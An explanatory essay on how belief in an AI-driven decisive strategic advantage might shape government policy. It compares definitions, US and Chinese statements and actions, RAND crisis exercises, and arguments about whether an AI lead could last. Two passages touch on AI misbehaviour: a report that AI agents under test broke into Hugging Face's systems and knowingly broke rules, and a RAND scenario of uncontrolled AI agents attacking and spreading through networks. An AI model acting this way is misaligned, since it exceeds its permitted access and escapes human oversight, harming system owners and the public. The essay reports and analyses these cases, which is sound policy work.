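# How belief in a decisive AI advantage could change what governments do

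## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and why belief in one matters

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other forms of power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and stay dominant. The term comes from writing on artificial intelligence (AI), where it describes what the first state, company or machine to reach very advanced AI might gain. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. But a leader who thinks a rival is about to gain such a lead has a reason to race, sabotage the rival's work or even go to war, and that reason feels just as strong if the leader is mistaken.

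Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A few researchers hold that it already exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems improve AI, so that each generation helps to build a better one sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that does world-class AI research at about a hundred times human speed, and whose owner makes ten thousand copies of it. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A competitor six months behind would then trail by what used to be five years of work. This is the main reason some people expect a small lead to grow into a decisive one.

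Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, that AI systems could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. Most new technologies have spread to multiple parties in this way.

### Four definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" a project "to achieve complete world domination". In his account, the holder is an AI project or the AI itself, and need not be a state. As Grace explains, Bostrom also distinguishes having the advantage from using it. A project could leave it unused, but one that used it fully would create what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough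 to solve all major problems of global coordination.

The definition is hard to apply even to the past. Readers who discussed Grace's summary disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. What counts as a decisive advantage also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. It adds that dominating rivals may be much harder than destroying them.

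"World domination" doesn't specify how much the holder must control or for how long. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is strict on both points. It uses a definition from forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely. Under this definition, a state has one if it can get the results it wants "across all levers of power" and can keep doing so with no time limit. Military superiority would not be enough if rivals could still get their way through trade or diplomacy, and a lead that lasted ten years would not qualify either.

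Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", which a state has once a nuclear rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and carry out that retaliation. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. Their definition does not cover trade or diplomacy, and it sets no minimum duration.

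Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents remained intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance as well, and would decide its rivals' fate.

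A state can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Suppose a state's AI lets it track every submarine and mobile missile launcher that its rival owns, and shoot down the few missiles that would survive a first strike. The rival starts a crash programme and, two years later, has new submarines that the AI cannot find. For those two years the leading state has a decisive military advantage in Katzke and Futerman's sense, but not a decisive strategic advantage in Patell and Guest's sense, because its position does not last. If the leader used those two years to disarm the rival and keep it disarmed, instead of waiting, its military advantage would become permanent.

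A state with a cyberweapon that can black out a continent, but without submarine tracking or missile defence, has subnuclear dominance. It meets none of the stricter tests, because its rival can still answer with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence limits what a state can force on its weaker adversaries, however advanced its technology.

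Other writers define the term differently. The blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* equates a decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a far more demanding standard, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) starts from a military advantage large enough to take over the world, then raises the question of whether propaganda and persuasion could achieve this without an attack. Two officials who agree about what every weapon can do and about every likely outcome can therefore still disagree about whether AI could give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", because one means a brief chance to disarm an enemy and the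 other means permanent rule.

### Terms for rivalry between states

A first-mover advantage is what a state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. It may be small or large, brief or lasting, and a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. Politicians rarely distinguish between the two. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Someone who expects world domination could say this, but so could someone who expects better weapons or larger exports. A leader's slogans are therefore weak evidence of what the leader believes, and they are not evidence of what the technology can do. Trump's government has also allowed the American company Nvidia to ship its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that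 Washington has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A state might build superintelligence only to avoid domination, but a rival that saw its data centres without knowing its motive would have to plan for the worst. Rendall and colleagues fear a self-fulfilling expectation, which is a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. They doubt that China is now racing the United States to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold.

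A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, which would have been preventive. The literature on AI doesn't always follow this distinction. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" for strikes on data centres and chip factories that would come before the dangerous system existed, which are preventive in the usual sense.

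### Four separate beliefs

"Believing in" a decisive strategic advantage covers at least four different opinions. Patell and Guest pull them apart when they list what an adversary of the United States might doubt. In general form, a leader may believe that:

- such an advantage is technically possible;
- a particular state is on course to get it;
- that state would use it against others;
- the advantage would last.

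A leader can hold any of these beliefs without holding the next. A Chinese official might think a decisive advantage is possible but doubt that the Americans are close to one. An ally of the United States might think the Americans are close but not worry about how they would behave.

Many people who write about AI hold several of these opinions as a package. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this package the "dominance doctrine". It holds that the first actor to develop superintelligence gains overwhelming superiority, can easily neutralize its opponents, and may then keep its position for good. They note that it also assumes the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it, since otherwise the advantage would belong to the machine. People who hold what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine" share most of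 the dominance doctrine's expectations about the pace of progress but reject the assumption of control.

### Acting on a false belief

Leaders act on estimates of AI capabilities, which spies cannot count the way they count planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of what AI systems can do as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions about the balance of power.

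Belief also matters because leaders who wait for proof of a rival's decisive advantage lose the chance to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman observe that attacking a rival's project makes sense only before the project succeeds, since if a state could still deter the winner afterwards, the winner's advantage would not be decisive. Attacking unnecessarily and failing to stop a real threat also have very different consequences, and to a leader who fears for the survival of the state, unnecessary sabotage can look like the less harmful mistake.

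It is just as easy to misjudge who controls a technology. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that played the board game Go better than any human. These military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An adversary could reason the same way about a commercial AI project with few links to any army.

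Nuclear deterrence is similarly vulnerable to mistaken beliefs, because it depends on each side's confidence that its own weapons would survive an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI might help a state locate an enemy's warheads, missiles and submarines, and that the "mere impression" of this ability might undermine deterrence. A government that thinks its submarines can be found has a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if the submarines are safe.

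Mistaken disbelief also affects what governments do. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this may lower the risk of preventive war, but that it also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. So a campaign to make governments take superintelligence seriously could make them more careful about losing control but also make preventive war more likely.

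### Why each belief calls for a different policy

If a government fears a decisive strategic advantage because it thinks one is technically possible, research can test that belief. Investment in second-strike forces can make the belief false, because a state that has protected its submarines and missiles well enough has less to fear from anyone's AI. A rival's promises would not help, because the worry is about physics and engineering.

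The belief that a particular state is on course for a decisive advantage is about the progress of actual projects, so the way to address it is with information. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres. Katzke and Futerman want a verification regime, meaning mechanisms to check that states are keeping an agreement not to build superintelligence. Inspections can calm a government if they reveal that its rival is further behind than it thought, but they can alarm it if they reveal that the rival is close to a decisive advantage.

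Inspection helps even less with the problem of intentions. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean undermining another country's survival, the worst thing a state could do with its advantage. They propose a policy of restraint, in which a state shows rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. This policy runs into the commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot easily bind itself now not to exploit its strength later.

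How long a rival expects the advantage to last affects how much reassurance it needs. As Patell and Guest point out, a government that expects to catch up in five years needs the leader's restraint to last about that long. It may prefer spending money on catching up to risking a war. But a short advantage is also dangerous because the leader may feel that it must act before the advantage ends, as in the example of the two-year lead in tracking submarines.

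Some invented numbers show how these beliefs combine. A leader might see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the rival is on course for it if it is possible, and a 25 per cent chance that the rival would then use it to destroy the leader's state. The chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. Even an attack certain to stop the rival's project would be worthwhile only if losing the state were more than twenty times as bad as the expected consequences of attacking, including any escalation. If the rival's restraint halved the third figure, the chance of destruction would fall to 2.5 per cent and the ratio would rise to forty. Better protection for the leader's missiles would have the same effect if it halved the first figure.

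Patell and Guest rely on this kind of reasoning when they argue that a modest gain in an adversary's confidence might be enough to keep it from going to war. The argument weakens as the fear of destruction grows, because a leader who sees the loss of the state as almost infinitely bad may attack over a 2.5 per cent risk as readily as over a 5 per cent risk. Patell and Guest also accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary convinced that the United States was on track to gain the advantage and wanted to use it for trampling.

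## Why governments neglected the idea and what is changing their minds

For about ten years after Bostrom's book came out in 2014, few politicians talked as if a lead in AI might let one state dominate the rest. They had reasons, some of them sensible, but those reasons have weakened at different speeds. By 2026, American politicians often described AI as a race that one country will win. It is much less clear that the American or Chinese government acts on that belief.

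### Lack of evidence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so officials can only be given thought experiments about what one could do to an enemy. Rendall and colleagues think this is why policymakers are likely to regard superintelligence as science fiction. The political scientist James Fearon raises a more careful doubt, asking how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real risk. This answers Fearon's objection, but it doesn't give defence ministries a specific threat to plan against.

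AGI is a more modest idea than superintelligence, but people don't agree on what it means either. In *Infinite Potential*, a report on crisis exercises at the American research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note that some definitions require an AI to match humans at every intellectual task, while others stress its ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. They think US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises rather than mainly being made in advance.

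Crises have often forced American presidents to change their foreign policy plans. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that George W. Bush planned to reduce the country's global commitments until the attacks of September 11, and that Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms the events might take.

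If governments learn mainly from events, a visible jump in what AI can do would change more minds than any argument, and an accident might too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. But such an incident shows that people can lose control of AI, not that a state could use AI to dominate its rivals. A leader might respond by slowing down, or by deciding that the United States should be the country that builds such powerful systems. Two months after the incident, a *New York Times* headline still described Washington as mostly slumbering while fears of an AI catastrophe grew.

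### Distant forecasts

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Six US presidential elections lay between the survey and that date, so it made sense for American officials to work on other problems.

More than half of the participants in the same survey also thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. An official who looked only at the predicted date would have missed how little time there might be to react afterwards.

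The predicted dates have since moved closer. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and Amadori and colleagues found that some supporters of the dominance doctrine forecast superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. These forecasts are opinions, and some come from people who run AI companies. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be harder to dismiss, because an intelligence explosion depends on that speed-up. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an explosion may already be visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering. Sceptics reply, they note, that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

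In 2023 many leading AI researchers, a good number of them independent of the industry, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This gave politicians a respectable reason to discuss very advanced AI. But the signatories were warning about extinction, and a politician could accept all of it without believing that any country would gain an advantage.

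### Research on narrow AI

Governments get many of their ideas about war and peace from scholars of international relations. According to Rendall and colleagues, these scholars have concentrated overwhelmingly on "narrow AI", systems that work only in a specific domain, such as recognising targets in drone footage. An official who consulted this research would have learned much more about autonomous weapons than about AGI. Narrow AI may decide a battle, and it fits easily into existing debates about arms control and crisis management, but it doesn't raise the question of whether one state could permanently overpower all others.

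Governments can no longer say that scholars have ignored AGI. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how competition over AGI could affect security, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors disagree sharply, so governments can't cite a scholarly consensus that AGI would be decisive. Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable, Miles Brundage argues that unrestrained competition invites disaster, and Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

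### The view that power comes from spreading AI

Some people have considered the idea of a decisive lead and rejected it. They think a country becomes powerful by spreading a technology through its economy and armed forces, a process called diffusion, and that inventing it first matters much less. Amadori and colleagues call a related group of views the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over much human work, but do not expect it to produce weapons that let one state prevail over all others.

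In a spring 2026 opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, one writer made the case for diffusion, arguing that AI improves continuously and has no single threshold that brings a decisive or permanent advantage. The American lead over China in the most advanced models, once thought to exceed a year, had shrunk to two or three months despite export controls on chips. China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and was adding more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Developers worldwide had downloaded the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba more than 700 million times. In war too, the writer argues, the advantage may go to whichever country puts AI into service fastest, but the American military can take over a year to certify a model and its vendor.

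How much a lead of two or three months matters depends on whether AI progress speeds up. If AI keeps improving at a steady rate, rivals will soon copy whatever the leader has, and the writer is right to look at robots and power stations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects an intelligence explosion, argues that even a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. The size of the gap today cannot settle this disagreement. If the gap widened quickly once AI systems did most of the research, that would be strong evidence against the diffusion view, while a gap that kept shrinking would support it.

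### Persuasion by companies and rivals

AI companies have encouraged governments to take the idea seriously. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American developer, says it is essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power. *Against racing to AGI* records similar arguments by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both link a more democratic world to democracies developing AGI first. These companies know more about their systems than any ministry does, but they also gain from policies that help them compete. Their statements are therefore better evidence of what officials are hearing than of what AI will do.

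A rival's behaviour can be just as persuasive. In the 2010s the United States announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military superiority through new technologies, including AI. Chinese military academics followed the strategy closely from the start, and China's reaction to it shaped the country's priorities for military innovation, according to a study from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. The American effort to stay ahead of China thus helped convince Chinese officers that these technologies mattered.

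DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later released a language model comparable to the leading American ones that needed about one-eleventh of the computing power, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). The release shocked the West and strengthened Beijing's belief that better software could make up for its lack of the best chips. It showed that China could catch up quickly, which may alarm an American who believes in a decisive lead but also suggests that such a lead would be difficult to keep.

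### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, were thinking about a military revolution based on AI long before most Western politicians. In March 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. According to an article on Lawfare, an American website on national-security law, PLA strategists saw AlphaGo's victories as a turning point. Its command of complex tactics suggested to them that AI could contribute to commanders' analysis and decisions, and might even surpass the human mind. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for humans to follow.

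Elsa Kania's report for the think tank CNAS (2017) concluded that China's military was trying to overtake the United States in military AI. Kania (2021) found that Chinese military leaders still saw AI as a unique opportunity to gain an operational advantage. She cites Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission. He described "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI plays a central part, as a strategic opportunity to surpass competitors.

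These officers believed in a first-mover advantage in war, or at least in a chance to jump ahead of a stronger opponent. That is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Their "singularity" was about the speed of combat and didn't require self-improving AI or a permanently dominant winner.

It's also hard to know how far such writings reflect official policy. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Chinese strategists and defense academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles. The PLA itself has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised warfare and has deliberately kept its definition of the term vague.

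### American statements since 2024

The full argument for a decisive advantage reached Washington mainly through Aschenbrenner. In his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage decisive even against nuclear deterrents. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he urged the United States to compete fiercely for the lead, partly so that it could use some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner held no public office, and although officials could read about the idea in his essays, the essays are not evidence of what officials believed.

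On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up part of the argument by recommending that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

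The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its recommendation even though it judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power. That judgment appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same annual report, which also says that China was pursuing many government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to develop advanced models. The commission cannot start or fund a programme, so its recommendation is evidence of what a group of influential advisers wanted, but little evidence of what the president or Congress wanted.

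The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the plan's statement that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. The writer in The Cipher Brief takes the plan as proof that Washington believes in a decisive race. But the plan's introduction associates victory with having the largest AI ecosystem and setting global standards, and a government could want both without expecting anyone to build a superintelligence.

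In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order instructs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. The mission is meant to speed up science with AI, whereas a year earlier the commission had proposed a government programme to obtain AGI.

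In January 2026, Mazarr (2026) wrote in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* that the United States had come to appreciate the importance of technological leadership after years of largely hands-off government. Officials' language grew stronger over the following months. On 23 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers and said that it could create superpowers. He cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*. At the same event, Senator Jim Banks called AI a "moral race" as well as an economic and military one.

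In September 2026 Trump insisted that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would stay ahead. He dismissed calls for a slowdown and, according to the *New York Times*, said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

Bessent, Mast, Banks and Trump all think it would be bad for China to lead in AI. But in these remarks, none of them makes clear whether he thinks a lead could let China dominate every rival, or how long it would last. Mast and Banks were also speaking at an event about export controls, where making the competition sound frightening helps the case for stricter rules.

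### What the United States has done

A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine the world's future would have strong reasons to fund its development, use the country's best laboratories, keep the work secret and deny advanced chips to its rival. The United States has done some of these things, but not consistently.

Most of the money for AI has come from private investors. An article in The Cipher Brief puts the commitments of American technology companies at more than $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that favours a stronger American effort, complained to Trump's transition team that the United States had no named national AGI programme. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) described AI Next, a $2 billion campaign by the Pentagon's research agency, as perhaps the most ambitious public effort so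 far. One year of the private commitments is more than 250 times that sum. The gap suggests that Washington hadn't started a Manhattan Project for AGI, but officials may still have been concerned and seen no need to pay for work that companies were already funding.

Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but it has repeatedly loosened those restrictions, as when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. Officials who believed that a few months' lead could decide everything would need a good reason to sell a rival more computing power, though they might think these particular chips would make little difference. The sales are therefore evidence, but not proof, that Washington doesn't believe the race is decisive.

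The government's treatment of its own experts is also hard to reconcile with an emergency. In early 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all federal employees still on probation. *Vox* reported that this meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. The government later declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred one of the country's strongest AI developers from supporting it.

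Most of these actions fit a government that wants American companies to lead a very important industry better than one that expects a decisive strategic advantage soon. But some officials may believe in that advantage while others sell chips or cut staff. Policy could also change quickly if those officials gained influence or a crisis seemed to prove them right.

### What Chinese leaders say and do

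China's 2017 national AI plan set targets for 2030, by when President Xi Jinping wants China to lead the world in AI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, compares those targets with a later forecast that put the 2030 AI market at $827 billion worldwide, $224 billion in the United States and $155 billion in China. The Chinese targets were only slightly more optimistic than the forecast, and they look like the goals of a country that wants a large new industry. Some forecasters think AGI could make income per person more than double every year, and a government that expected this would presumably have set very different goals.

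Xi's language has become grander since then. In January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", compared it to the industrial revolution and asked for a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove the bottlenecks in Chinese technology. TechRadar reports that in the same speech he warned provincial governments against reckless spending. Earlier enthusiasm had left data centres with unused computing power, and the authorities had begun to sell the surplus. A government in a desperate race to superintelligence would probably use all its computing power, though these scattered centres may not have suited the training of the largest models.

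At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi grouped AI with earlier inventions such as the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked how humans should get along with "thinking machines" and wanted AI to always remain under human control. He said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also promoted AI Plus, a national programme that puts the diffusion view into practice by applying AI to existing activities. These include industry, agriculture, healthcare, education, transport and public services, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026).

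Xi would have had reason to give this speech whatever he believed, because a country in second place benefits if others agree that nobody should dominate. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) quotes the analyst Poe Zhao as saying that the United States keeps a clear lead in advanced chips and the most expensive kinds of model development. Xi's call for cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what he privately believes, and Trump's slogans are about equally weak evidence of what Trump believes.

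Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. SCSP names two research institutes that state this aim, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and argues that China is better organised than the United States to reach it. Amadori and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba has made AGI his company's primary objective. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an account of a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress faced simulated Chinese cyberattacks, says that China had just declared its intention to dominate the United States in AI. The principles Xi set out that month do not amount to such a declaration.

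Research institutes and companies can pursue AGI without their country racing to superintelligence. Their leaders may want scientific prestige or profits, and the government may support them for the same reasons it supports makers of electric cars. Evidence that Beijing believed in a decisive advantage would include signs that senior leaders expected superintelligence soon and were concentrating money, chips and researchers on getting it first. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving that way, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

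The behaviour of Chinese companies supports this reading. Many of them release their models openly, so anyone, including American competitors, can download and study them. An article in The Cipher Brief gives commercial reasons for this: Alibaba wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Xi also encourages open source. A state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best work. However, a country that is behind gives up little by publishing, and China could end the practice if its companies took the lead.

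Public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders want to be first in AI and expect it to transform industry and war, but they have given little sign that they expect it to let one state dominate the world. A secret programme is still possible, and foreign researchers who rely on speeches and published plans would probably miss it in its early stages.

### How officials might react in a crisis

Since statements and budgets give mixed evidence, RAND has tried to learn how officials would think if they had to decide. In October 2025 it published the results of exercises in which participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. Each exercise lasted about two hours and simulated a crisis set twelve to eighteen months in the future.

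Smith and colleagues describe four runs of one scenario. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption around the world. The participants don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

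The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They recognised that it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its help. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action. They also looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres.

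The exercises show how a mistake about who caused a disaster could turn a shared danger into a confrontation, but they are weak evidence of what officials believe. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One of the four groups had only one government participant. The researchers changed the scenario slightly between runs and drew their findings from notes of the discussions, without a comparison group. They also built the loss of control into the scenario, so the participants' concern about it doesn't mean they thought it likely.

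A companion report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), is closer to the question of a decisive advantage. It describes six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. China's entire core AI industry was worth a little over 1.2 trillion yuan (roughly $170 billion) in 2025, so the imagined programme is far larger than anything China is publicly known to have started.

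Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Participants' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage from AGI would last.

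This pattern is consistent with the idea that belief in a large advantage makes officials more willing to take risks. It could also arise because participants who already distrusted China were quicker both to believe in the advantage and to recommend aggressive measures. RAND did not assign beliefs to participants at random, so its exercises cannot separate the two explanations.

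## Whether an AI lead could be decisive

The argument that an AI lead could be decisive starts with a country that has a small lead, which grows because its AI systems do the research that improves AI. The country then uses its lead to develop new weapons or a much larger economy, and with these it overcomes its rivals' nuclear deterrents before they can catch up or protect themselves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner gave a bold version of this argument, predicting hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's military, "impenetrable" missile defence, and economic growth of perhaps tens of per cent a year.

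### How far ahead the leader is

The American lead over China in AI seems to be about seven months and could easily reverse, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. As long as Chinese companies publish their best models, a third country that downloads them is about as far behind the United States as China is. But Pimpale expects Russia to depend in the 2030s on open models several years behind the best. These figures are only about AI systems, and a country that is ahead in AI can be behind in factories or power stations.

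An intelligence explosion could turn a seven-month lead into years of progress at the old rate. But once the rival reaches the same point, it speeds up too, so it is still only seven months behind, although the gap between their systems is much larger than before. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those seven months to do something the rival cannot undo.

The speed of the explosion therefore matters. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale notes that some early writers on superintelligence expected people to program it explicitly, without lengthy training. Such a system might have gone from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks. Today's language models take a long time to train, so he expects the same change to take months or years. Several projects could go through it at about the same time, with none far ahead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American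 Competition for the Soul of AI* adds that dominance would require a breakthrough the leader could keep to itself.

AI breakthroughs have been hard to keep secret so far. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors soon copied the method. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, or steal the finished model. Congress has held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", at which Chan (2026) testified on China's AI strategy. Pimpale suspects that leaks are the main reason the leading laboratories are so evenly matched, and that the gaps between them could widen if governments guarded AI research like military secrets.

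Copying is also worth less when progress is fast. A thief gets the model that existed on the day of the theft, which may soon be out of date, and needs enough chips to run it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, tries to estimate how much of a lead would survive. Sytsma starts from research suggesting that AI software doubles in effectiveness about every six months, a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research makes this four times faster for the leader alone, that only half of software progress matters for the overall quality of a country's AI, and that rivals cancel out three-quarters of the speed-up by copying. The remaining advantage is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.5, so the gap would widen by itself at a continuous rate of roughly 50 per cent a year.

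Sytsma chose the half and the quarter for simplicity, and he uses the result as an upper limit. At the lower end of his range, the gap shrinks by 30 per cent a year because knowledge spreads faster than the leader can add to it. Nobody has yet observed a country in which AI does most AI research, so there isn't enough evidence to tell where in this range the true figure lies.

### Turning AI into weapons

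A new weapon has to be built and tested as well as designed, so AI that only speeds up the thinking can shorten its development only so far. A ten-year weapons programme might involve six years of design and calculation and four years of building and testing. AI that made the thinking ten times faster would shorten the programme to 4.6 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not shorten it to less than four. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Pimpale expects it to apply even to extremely capable AI, because people would still have to run the experiments.

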